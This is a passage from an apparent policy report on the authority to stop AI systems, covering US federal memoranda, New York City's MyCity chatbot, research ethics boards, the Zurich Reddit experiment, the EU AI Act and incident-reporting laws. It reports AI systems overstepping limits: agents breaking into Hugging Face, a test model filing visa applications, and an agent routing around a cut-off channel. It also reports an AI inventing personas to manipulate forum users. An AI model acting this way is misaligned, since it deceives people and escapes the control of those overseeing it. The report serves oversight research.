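Neither version gave the board an express power to stop a system. The 2024 board had a more definite role, because an agency could use it to carry out the independent evaluation of a system. But the board only had to meet twice a year, which is too infrequent to contain an incident.

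The chief AI officer lost more when M-25-21 replaced M-24-10. Under M-24-10, the officer had to work with other officials to establish controls that would keep non-compliant AI out of use, including by helping them evaluate authorizations to operate. That duty connected the officer with people who had practical control over systems. M-25-21 has no equivalent duty, although agencies may keep such controls. M-24-10 also tied the duty to stop using a system more directly to harm, and its wording, "as soon as is practicable", at least required agencies to act quickly.

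M-25-21 moves more decisions down to the people who run the programmes. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes it as a more flexible and agency-driven model. This could allow an agency to stop a system faster, because a programme official who notices a fault may not need anyone's permission to act. However, the same official depends on the system and may have argued for buying it, which could keep them from stopping it. The memorandum requires an independent reviewer to examine the impact assessment, but the reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, who can sign off despite any objections.

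### What the public record reveals about federal stops

The memorandum gave agencies 180 days, until 30 September 2025, to publish compliance plans, and a year, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least annually, with exceptions for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Each agency must publish a summary of every waiver and of every decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact, or state that it has none.

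These rules produce a better record of decisions to keep using a system than of decisions to stop. An agency that excuses a system from a safeguard must tell OMB and publish its reasons, as far as law and policy allow, but the memorandum sets no comparable duty for switching a system off. If a system disappears from the inventory from one year to the next, the agency may have withdrawn it after an incident, replaced it with a newer product or merged two entries. Similarly, a small number of waivers could mean that agencies follow the practices, that they stopped using systems that didn't comply, or that officials classified few systems as high-impact.

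Outside pressure to stop a system is limited too. OMB can ask an agency for evidence that it follows the minimum practices, but the agency assesses its own compliance first. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public. If the agent wrongly closed a claimant's file, the claimant could ask for a human review and perhaps an appeal, but could not use the memorandum to make the agency turn the agent off.

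### The MyCity chatbot

The power to stop an AI system has little effect if the person who holds it would rather keep the system running. This happened in New York City, where an official chatbot stayed online for about 22 months after journalists showed that it was advising businesses to break the law.

The city launched the chatbot in October 2023 under Mayor Eric Adams, as part of MyCity, a large project to bring city services together online. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and answered business owners' questions about the city's rules. It could do harm only if an owner acted on its advice, so the incident developed more slowly than one involving an AI agent might, and the city had more time to respond.

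The Markup published *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* on 29 March 2024. The chatbot had told its reporters that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. The chatbot also indicated that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances. Such errors are hard for a user to spot. For example, according to Wilkins's *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC’s Disastrous AI Chatbot*, the chatbot correctly described an employer's duty to report tips and then concluded from it that the employer could keep some of them.

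Adams responded within four days, saying at a press conference on 2 April that the chatbot would stay online while his staff fixed it, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). He conceded that its answers were "wrong in some areas", a remark that Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) also reports. The city added a more prominent warning that users should not treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot that same day whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

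The city kept trying to improve the chatbot. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told a City Council hearing that his staff had moved it from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a newer model from OpenAI (citymeetings.nyc, 2024). At another hearing that October, Council Member Erik Bottcher asked how accurate the chatbot had become. Alex Foard, answering for the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), mentioned improvements but deferred to the responsible team for details (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024). A year and two months later, the New York City Comptroller (2025), the city's elected auditor, still found that the chatbot did not consistently give accurate or reliable information.

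Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026. Later that month he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the earlier coverage and suggested the cut to him. His office had no date for the shutdown when the article appeared on 30 January. By 4 February the chatbot was offline, and its page carried a notice that the "beta test has ended".

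Divided into the four parts of response time, the record looks like this:

| Part | Under Adams | Under Mamdani |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Press report, 29 March 2024, about five months after launch | Errors already public |
| Notification | Adams had the report by 2 April 2024 | Transition team member told the mayor |
| Decision | Keep the chatbot online, 2 April 2024 | Take it down, late January 2026 |
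| Action | Warnings, then a newer model | Offline by 4 February 2026 |

City staff may have noticed wrong answers before the journalists did, so the detection date is the latest possible one. The Markup's follow-up reports identify no business owner who broke the law because of the chatbot, so the harm done over those 22 months is unknown.

### What the city's AI committee could do

New York City announced an AI Steering Committee and an advisory network of outside experts on 7 March 2024, StateScoop reported. This was about five months after the chatbot's launch, too late for the committee to approve it, and three weeks before The Markup's investigation.

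The committee had 23 representatives from 16 agencies, and its job was to support the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) in carrying out the city's AI plan, according to Government Technology. It met quarterly to review progress and share good practice, according to OTI's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2024). The 2025 edition of the report describes the committee's role as giving "input" on agencies' needs and concerns, which is an advisory role. Neither report mentions a power to approve or suspend a system.

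The process for reviewing AI systems already in use was also unfinished. The city's AI plan included ongoing monitoring of these systems, and OTI listed this work as "To Come" in October 2024 and "In Progress" in October 2025. By then, OTI had drafted a risk review and a monitoring process and tried them on several projects.

The committee's position in the city government was a further weakness. Fraser, its chair, told the City Council that it sat under the chief technology officer and had no funding of its own, according to citymeetings.nyc's *How does the steering committee operate* (2024). He also testified that people in OTI, the office he ran, had led the chatbot project and helped build it. If the committee had discussed taking the chatbot down, Fraser would have been judging his own office's work.

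Other bodies could apply outside pressure but could not order a stop either. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the MyCity project, on which the city had spent over $100 million, was poorly managed. OTI disagreed with every recommendation and chose to make no changes. City Council members could question officials in public and propose laws. According to the New York City Council, OTI opposed their proposed legislation on AI oversight at the hearing on 28 October 2024.

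### Procedure, missing authority or a choice?

Neither slow procedure nor technical difficulty explains the delay. Adams made his decision four days after the first report, without waiting for a committee or a review. Even the quarterly Steering Committee could have met about seven times before the chatbot came down. The new administration went from a public announcement to a shutdown in about a week.

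The chatbot stayed in use partly because the committee lacked the authority to stop it, but mainly because one mayor decided to keep it. The next mayor removed it, so someone in the city government had the power to stop it throughout.

Adams defended that choice by arguing that the chatbot needed real users to improve. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an early online map service that made mistakes at first and got better. Improvement with use is a reasonable hope for many kinds of software, and some of the chatbot's answers did get better. A chatbot with a few errors might also help a shopkeeper more than a city website she can't navigate.

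But the city could have tested the chatbot with its own lawyers and a small group of volunteers before opening it to the public. A driver soon notices a wrong turn on a map, but a shop owner may not learn that she has broken employment law until a worker complains. Shortly before the investigation appeared, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, said that government could not risk losing people's trust in such a tool "even one time". The warnings on the page left business owners to check the answers themselves, although they were using the chatbot because they didn't know the rules.

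Giving the Steering Committee formal power to suspend the chatbot might have changed little. Its members came from city agencies, its chair's office had helped build the chatbot, and the mayor had publicly promised to make it the best in the world. Few officials in their position would have voted to switch it off. The chatbot was eventually shut down because press coverage kept the problem visible and a new mayor with no attachment to the project was looking for savings, not because of AI oversight. If the city's budget had been in better shape, the chatbot might have lasted longer.

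The federal rules might not have required an agency to discontinue a similar chatbot either. Vought's list of systems presumed to be high-impact covers AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency's own decision or action, but the MyCity chatbot informed decisions by shopkeepers and landlords. Under the broader general definition, an official could argue that wrong legal advice has a significant effect on tenants and workers, but could just as easily conclude that the chatbot only supplied information. In that case, the duty to discontinue would not apply.

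New York's City Council has since tried to create a body with a firmer role. A law it passed in 2025 requires an independent Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of the tools city agencies use and set up a process for public complaints and corrective action. The office was due by June 2026. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported that the city's budget included $1.4 million for six employees but that there was no sign the office existed yet. Its value in a case like MyCity will depend on whether "corrective action" includes taking a tool offline when the mayor wants to keep it.

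## Can a research ethics board halt an AI study that is under way?

Federal regulation gives research ethics boards in the United States the power to halt a study that is under way. A board does this by suspending its approval of the research, so if the AI system in the study also does ordinary office work, it may keep running.

### What the regulation lets a board suspend

A research ethics board, or IRB, may suspend or terminate its approval of a study if the researchers are not following the board's requirements or if the research "has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects" (45 CFR 46.113, *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, eCFR). The board must state its reasons and promptly inform the investigator, the appropriate officials at the institution and the head of the federal department or agency concerned.

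The first ground makes the power much easier to use, because the board only has to show that the researchers departed from what it approved, not that anyone was hurt. Even the second ground requires only an association with harm, not proof that the research caused it. By comparison, Georgia Tech's draft AI policy lets officers suspend a tool once its harmful consequences are "confirmed".

Section 46.113 is part of the Common Rule, the federal policy on research involving people. The US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) also bars university officials from approving a study that the board has not approved, though they may reject one that it has. Kennesaw State's provost, who makes the final decision on AI tools there, could not approve a study without the board's approval. A board must also have at least one member with no ties to the institution, and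 members may not review projects in which they have a conflict of interest. A similar conflict-of-interest rule would have kept the chair of New York's AI steering committee from judging a chatbot that his own office had helped build.

Suppose a psychologist is studying how applicants react to rejection letters from the university's AI admissions agent, and some of them become seriously distressed. If the board suspends its approval, she must stop recruiting applicants and collecting data from them. The admissions office can keep sending letters, because it never needed the board's approval for that. If she had built the agent solely for her experiment, nobody would have permission to run it after the suspension, but someone would still have to turn it off.

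### Why an office agent normally falls outside

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An AI agent that follows up on missing documents is not designed to do this, even if it writes to thousands of people. The rule also covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, although universities can apply the same procedures more widely.

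The boundary is less clear when an office studies its own work. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one quality-improvement study through 14 boards. Twelve approved it through a shorter procedure and two took it to a full meeting. The boards took 14 days on average, but the local investigators had taken 45 days to submit the study. Patel and colleagues attribute that delay partly to unclear definitions and differing readings of the rules. An admissions office that tested two versions of its agent's letters and planned to publish the results could have the same difficulty.

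A federal benefits office might not need a board's approval even if it did study its AI agent. The Common Rule exempts research projects that federal agencies conduct or support to evaluate or improve public benefit programmes, including the procedures for obtaining benefits. The agency must still list the project publicly before it starts.

### How boards act between meetings

A full board can approve research only when a majority of its members are present, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. For certain low-risk studies, and for minor changes to approved ones, the chair or an experienced member can carry out an "expedited" review alone. That reviewer can approve the research or require changes, but HHS's regulations do not allow a single reviewer to disapprove it, so expedited review is of little use for stopping a study.

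Section 46.113 gives the power of suspension to the board and contains no emergency procedure. Universities have added their own, through delegated authority:

- Under Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 9-3*, the chair or vice-chair may suspend approval on an urgent basis. The full board later decides whether to continue or lift the suspension, and only the full board may end a study permanently. The chair can also call an emergency meeting.
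- Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on Suspension or Termination of IRB Approved Research* (2025) goes further. A chair, or the official responsible for research, may suspend or even terminate a study if protecting participants cannot wait for a meeting. The board hears about it at its next one.
- At Marywood University, the provost or assistant provost can act in urgent situations.

These rules establish in advance who has the authority to halt a study outside working hours, but none guarantees that the chair can be reached or limits how many hours the decision can take.

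The investigator can act even sooner. Researchers normally need the board's approval before they change a study, but the Common Rule makes an exception for changes needed to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to participants. The psychologist could stop her experiment that evening and tell the board afterwards.

A board can halt a study first and report to the regulator afterwards. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) sets no fixed deadline for a "prompt" report. OHRP (2022) suggests reporting a serious incident within days and a less serious one within perhaps a few weeks. Its staff generally do an initial review of a report within two business days.

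A board must first learn that something is wrong, usually through a periodic review, a quality visit, a report from the investigator or a complaint, according to Marywood's policy. Studies that needed a full meeting generally come back for review at least once a year, but studies eligible for expedited review need not come back unless the board decides otherwise. A chatbot experiment that looked harmless at the start could therefore finish without the board seeing it again.

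Boards do use their power to halt studies. *Incident Reports and Corrective Actions Received by OHRP*, by Ramnath, Cheaves and colleagues, examined 6,511 reports received from 2008 to 2014. The reports included 734 complete suspensions of approval, 1,030 suspensions of new enrolment and 274 terminations. The count does not show how many days passed before a board acted, or what share of all studies were affected. The more recent figures in OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* add up to 967 incident reports for fiscal 2025 but do not separate out suspensions.

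### How long reviews take

Published studies have timed approvals rather than suspensions, so they are only an indirect guide to how fast a board could stop a study. Three of them report median times for a known number of decisions. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* compared medical committees' handling of pandemic studies with their ordinary work a year earlier. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked a single brain injury study across many centres, and *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* did something similar with two studies.

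| What the researchers timed | Decisions | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch committees, ordinary studies, 2019 | 443 | 98 days | 1 to 363 days (full range) |
| Dutch committees, COVID-19 studies, 2020 | 28 | 10.5 days | 1 to 70 days (full range) |
| One brain-injury study at European centres | 58 | 114 days | 75 to 224 days (middle half) |
| Two studies at university and state medical boards | 34 | 38.5 days | 10 to 83 days (middle half) |

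Much of this time is spent outside the committee. In the ordinary Dutch cases, the committees accounted for a median of 50 days. *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)* describes a committee that took an average of 56 days to approve each of 222 protocols. Protocols waited an average of 16 days for the monthly meeting, and investigators took an average of 36 days to answer the committee's comments. An emergency suspension would avoid the wait for investigators, because the board can stop a study without a revised protocol.

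"Expedited" review requires fewer people to agree, but it is often not much faster, since even a single reviewer can take two weeks to get to a file. *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* reports that the World Health Organization's ethics committee reviewed Ebola studies in a median of 18 working days with the full committee (range 4 to 32) and 17 with the expedited procedure (range 0 to 26). *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that, before the pandemic, expedited reviews took a median of 15.5 working days and regular reviews took 9.5.

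The Dutch figures show that committees can work about six times faster when they treat a matter as urgent, since their own share of the time fell from a median of 50 days to 8. Eight days would still be a long time to leave a faulty agent running, so a chair's emergency powers are more relevant here than any improvement in the review itself.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Many clinical trials have a second body, called a data and safety monitoring board or data monitoring committee, that examines the results as they accumulate. Its members are usually doctors and statisticians with no stake in the trial. Unlike many ethics boards, they have a set date for reviewing the evidence and a written description of what would be bad enough to stop the trial.

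One example is a trial of drug treatment before and after surgery for bowel cancer that has spread within the abdomen, described in *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC*.

1. Before the trial, its designers schedule three interim looks, after 80, 160 and 240 patients have completed treatment.
2. They also write down two reasons to stop at the first look. One is that fewer than half the patients receiving the new treatment have complete surgery. The other is that the rate of major complications is at least 20 per cent higher in that group than in the comparison group.
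3. At each look, the data manager and the trial's statistician give the data to three independent members, who advise on whether to continue.
4. The trial's steering committee makes the final decision. It sends the advice to the ethics committee, and must tell that committee if it does not follow some part of it.

The monitoring committee can only advise, but if the steering committee ignores its advice, it has to tell another body that it did so. Virginia Tech and UT Austin publish no comparable requirement for the leaders who receive their AI committees' advice.

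Other trials divide the work differently. In a British trial of drugs to prevent blood clots after vein treatment, reported in *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, the monitoring committee approves the detailed stopping boundaries before it sees results that show who received which treatment, so nobody can adjust the boundaries to suit the data. They apply to a single look at the data at the halfway point and are not binding. The committee can also decide to stop the trial at any time, without a statistical test, if it sees avoidable harm. The steering committee then endorses the decision. In a trial of a device to protect the brain during a heart procedure, described in *Rationale and design of a randomized clinical trial*, the sponsor, which is the organisation responsible for the trial, can stop it at any time for safety.

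*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what trial protocols should contain, recommends that designers set out in advance any interim analyses and stopping guidelines, including who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to end the trial.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

An ethics committee's opinion had little practical effect on an AI experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They posted nearly 1,800 comments in more than 1,000 discussions, according to the University of Lausanne. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and nobody told the users they were part of an experiment.

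The AI invented personal histories. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum's moderators list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second AI model had inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories, so that the comments could appeal to them personally. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions to that model, which included the false claim that the users had given informed consent.

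The researchers reported that they had manually reviewed every comment for harmfulness. If they did this before posting, the system was not an AI agent in the sense used here, because a person approved each step. The case would then also show that human approval can fail as a safeguard, since the reviewers were checking for harm and apparently did not regard an invented account of rape as disqualifying.

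The Reddit experiment was one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in 2024, as Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post. According to the university's statement to 404 Media, the committee considered the experiment "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

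The researchers broke the forum's rules anyway, and Retraction Watch later reported that they had not heeded the recommendations. The university described its committee's assessments as recommendations that are "not legally binding" and held the researchers responsible for their own project. Yet when the researchers wrote to the moderators, they called the study "approved" and gave an approval number. An outsider would reasonably have assumed that the committee had given permission and could have refused it.

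Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national ethics commission, argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants are providing a service and must therefore be told of the risks, even low ones. The researchers answered that disclosure would have made the experiment unfeasible. That is probably true of this design, but it does not explain why they could not consult the moderators, who would have refused.

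The committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on users' values. The plan was fairly loose, because the application relied on a provision that lets researchers submit a group of studies before they have fully defined each one. According to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments during the experiment without first consulting the committee.

Nobody outside the research team discovered the experiment before the researchers told the forum's moderators about it in March 2025, as they had planned. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, but its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known about the experiment. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its reply before telling the forum's users in late April.

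The chair of the university's committee reported a careful investigation and a formal warning to the principal investigator. The committee promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. It had no legal authority to block publication, and the university initially argued against doing so because the insights were important and the risks "minimal". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) includes comments from Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. After the publicity, the researchers chose not to publish, and the university announced a further inquiry into the study and its own review process.

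The experiment was over before anyone who might have objected heard of it. A committee with binding powers could have made compliance with Reddit's rules a condition at the start, which might well have prevented the study. A power to suspend the study would have helped less, because the board would first have had to find out about the switch to personalised arguments, and the researchers who made the switch were best placed to report it. If an American board had approved the original plan under the Common Rule, the switch would have given it a clear reason to suspend approval without having to decide whether the users suffered serious harm. Unapproved changes of this kind made up about half of the serious noncompliance that Ramnath and colleagues counted.

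### What an AI committee could borrow

The written authority is the easiest feature to copy. A university could give its AI committee the power to suspend a system on the same two grounds, let the chair use that power alone in an emergency, and require a full meeting to confirm or lift the suspension. It could write this into the committee's charter without a federal law, although a charter is easier to amend or ignore than a regulation that a federal agency enforces. The university could also forbid officials to restart a system while the committee's suspension is in force, as Michigan State University does for research.

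Stopping rules from clinical trials can also work in AI studies, but the response has to be faster. A trial may need months to treat its first 80 patients, so its monitors have time to meet. An admissions agent could handle 80 files in a morning, so software or a duty officer would need to apply its stopping rule. These rules are useful because people agree on the threshold before they have results to defend.

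A protocol is harder to reproduce for office systems. It describes what researchers will do, to whom and for how long, so a board can compare the plan with what happened. Office systems rarely come with such a description. Staff find new uses for them, and a vendor may replace the underlying model without any action by the university. An AI committee could demand a list of permitted actions and require approval for changes, much as Kennesaw State requires a new submission when a tool changes significantly. But if every small change needed a review like those in the Dutch or Mozambican figures, staff would have a strong incentive not to report changes.

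Research also has a principal investigator, who receives the board's notice and is responsible for the whole study. Control of the admissions agent may be split between the director of admissions, the IT department and a vendor, so a director who receives a suspension notice might be unable to carry it out. The committee would have to name both the system owner and the person with technical access, and check both names after staff changes.

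The consequences of stopping also differ. Halting the Reddit experiment would have inconvenienced a few researchers, whereas halting a benefits agent could delay payments to people who need them. Stopping a medical trial can also hurt its patients, and medical research has a partial solution. Michigan State's board can stop enrolment, or one component of a study, while the rest continues, and Ramnath and colleagues counted more suspensions of enrolment than complete suspensions. An AI committee could likewise bar an agent from closing files but let it keep checking documents, if the agent's permissions have been set up so that each can be withdrawn separately.

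## What does the law say about stopping an AI system and reporting an incident?

Few AI laws require anyone to stop a running system. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for public bodies that use AI, but its main requirements to stop a system do not apply until December 2027. Several laws require companies to report incidents to regulators, but the regulators may have no duty to tell the university or agency affected.

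### Seven binding rules among forty instruments

*The Law of Stop*, which also counted how often anyone stopped a harmful AI system, surveys forty legal and policy instruments. Perez chose laws, international agreements, technical standards and company safety frameworks whose main purpose is to govern AI, and left out instruments such as traffic codes that also cover self-driving cars. Perez acknowledges that the list is probably incomplete.

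Only seven of the forty instruments Perez reviewed contain a binding stop rule. Such a rule could be a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build the system so that it can be stopped.

| Law | Who can or must act | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | The organisation using the system and its human overseer; regulators can order a withdrawal or recall | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | The running system, or its availability on the market |
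| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency, by a request to a developer, provider or user | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | Developers and providers; state agencies can require it | A serious incident | The running system |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | The science minister | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | The service |
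| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers; regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content | The content, or the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers; regulators can order a stop | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct faults | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider, by revoking a licence within 96 hours | A licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output | That licensee's use |

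Only the first three laws target a system in operation. The others provide for cutting off a service or a customer, but the system may keep running elsewhere.

The count of seven depends partly on how Perez divided the list. Thirteen of the forty entries are US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which contains a stop rule. If they counted as one entry, the result would be seven out of 28. The list also leaves out M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to discontinue some AI systems. There is therefore slightly more law on stopping AI in public bodies than the survey suggests.

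According to Perez, none of the seven laws fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may restart. This is a particular problem for agents, which depend on parts that different organisations control. If a university cuts off its admissions agent's access to the mail server, the agent's program may try another channel. If the company behind the model stops answering the program's requests, instructions that the model has already issued may still be carried out. No instrument in the survey provides for halting an agent in several places at once.

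### A public body under the EU AI Act

The Act's high-risk uses include deciding who gets into a university and who receives a public benefit. Under the Act, the company that supplies such a system is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. If a European benefits office used a vendor's agent to close claimants' files, the rules would apply roughly as follows.

1. The provider must design the system so that a person can stop it. Article 14 calls for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.
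2. The office must assign people to oversee the system. Under Article 26, they need the necessary competence, training and authority.
3. The office monitors the system against the provider's instructions. If it has reason to consider that even correct use may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, along with the market surveillance authority, which is the national regulator.
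4. The provider takes corrective action, which may include disabling or recalling the system, and informs the organisations that use it. It must also report any serious incident to the regulator under Article 73.
5. If the system breaks the rules, the regulator can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the regulator can impose the measure itself.

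The third step is by far the fastest way to stop the agent, because the office can take it without waiting for the regulator. "Reason to consider" is also a lower threshold than the "confirmed" consequences in Georgia Tech's draft policy. A handful of wrongly closed files would probably justify suspending the agent on a Friday evening.

A public benefits office or state university that uses an AI system is itself a public authority. It has the Article 14 stop button and must suspend use when the risk arises. Perez's claim that no public authority can invoke the stop is therefore right for regulators but not for these users. Perez also notes that regulators can stop a running system indirectly through a recall, because the Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system.

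Perez also objects that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension. It places the duty on the deployer as a whole, much as M-25-21 places its duty on "the agency". Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, which partly answers the objection, but an overseer who can reject one wrong decision may still be unsure whether they can close a service for the weekend. A committee could settle this when it approves the system by naming the overseer and stating that their authority includes suspension.

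Perez also criticizes the trigger as "self-judging". The deployer must decide for itself whether there is a risk, using the provider's instructions and without being able to inspect the model. This is a serious weakness when faults are hard to see, such as a small bias in how a system ranks applicants. It matters less when an agent closes files even though the documents have arrived, because the office's own records show the mistake.

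A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. A university that turned a general writing assistant into a tool for deciding admissions might therefore have to report serious incidents itself, even though a separate company still controlled the model.

The people affected have weaker rights. The deployer must tell them when it uses a high-risk system in a decision about them. They can ask the deployer to explain the system's role, and they can complain to the regulator. However, the regulator only has to take the complaint into account, so a claimant who lost her payments could not force anyone to stop the agent.

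### The delay to December 2027

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as admissions and benefits, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

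The Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, and providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have had their own duties since August 2025. According to Perez, the European Commission can make such a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not yet require a university to suspend its agent unless the university is using AI in one of the banned ways. Article 26's rule is only a few lines long, so a university could adopt it as its own policy now.

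### Deadlines for reporting an incident

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the companies that develop the most capable "frontier" models. The deadlines for these laws and the EU Act look like this:

| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed with the high-risk duties |
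| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Both state laws, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Frontier developer | An authority with jurisdiction, such as the police | 24 hours | As above |
| California's proposal of November 2026 | Frontier developer | State agencies | 48 hours | Not law |

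California's reporting deadlines run from when a developer discovers the incident, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. If an agent acts unnoticed for a month, the developer can still report on time six weeks after the agent began. The deadlines are for notification rather than containment, so a company could meet one while the system was still running.

Many incidents at universities and agencies would not be reportable under SB 53. A university isn't a frontier developer, and false letters about missing documents are far from what the law means by a critical safety incident. Even for frontier developers, the list of reportable incidents is short. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it covers events outside an evaluation, such as injury, death or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for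 sharing AI models. The law may not cover the break-in because it happened during a test of the agents' hacking skills. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The public learned of that break-in through voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. OpenAI published a first account on 21 July and a technical report on 26 August, which was fairly quick for the industry. OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed similar incidents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

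OpenAI has since published its own disclosure framework, dated 16 September. It covers unauthorised actions by OpenAI's models in training as well as in use, even if they cause no harm, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026). In this respect it is broader than California's law. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI warns that individual reports do not show how often its models misbehave.

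### Who finds out

A report to a regulator may never reach the institution that an agent has harmed. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, according to the bill's digest, reproduced by Sidley. The state publishes only an annual, anonymised summary. New York's law has a similar exemption, and Perez finds no requirement in either state or in the EU to publish individual reports. Neither state law specifies what officials must do with the reports they receive.

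A detailed public report might show attackers how to repeat the incident, and companies may admit more if their reports are confidential. Regulators could still warn the affected institution without publishing anything.

The EU Act gives customers slightly more protection, because a provider that takes corrective action must inform the organisations using its system. This doesn't help an institution affected by a system it never used. Services Australia, for example, received late notice of an intrusion in 2026. Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and another in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them.

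Universities and agencies can also report incidents themselves. California's reporting portal accepts confidential reports from members of the public as well as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These reports could help officials connect incidents at several institutions, but they would not oblige the developer to reply.

### The White House accord and the task force

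The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains no provision for stopping an AI system. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Perez writes that the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". If an audit found that a company could not shut down its own model, the accord would not require the company to fix that.

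Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, in October, it agreed to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It did not discuss new laws or rules. According to UA.News, the task force later described reporting as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News's account of the statement mentioned no sanctions or ways to check compliance.

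The emphasis changed on 12 November, when officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months so that companies would be more willing to report them, according to a Bloomberg account in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The task force also discussed national reporting standards for AI developers and how operators of critical services, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. It announced no new mandate, and Campus Technology points out that the discussions produced no rule on who must report, what triggers a report or how soon it is due.

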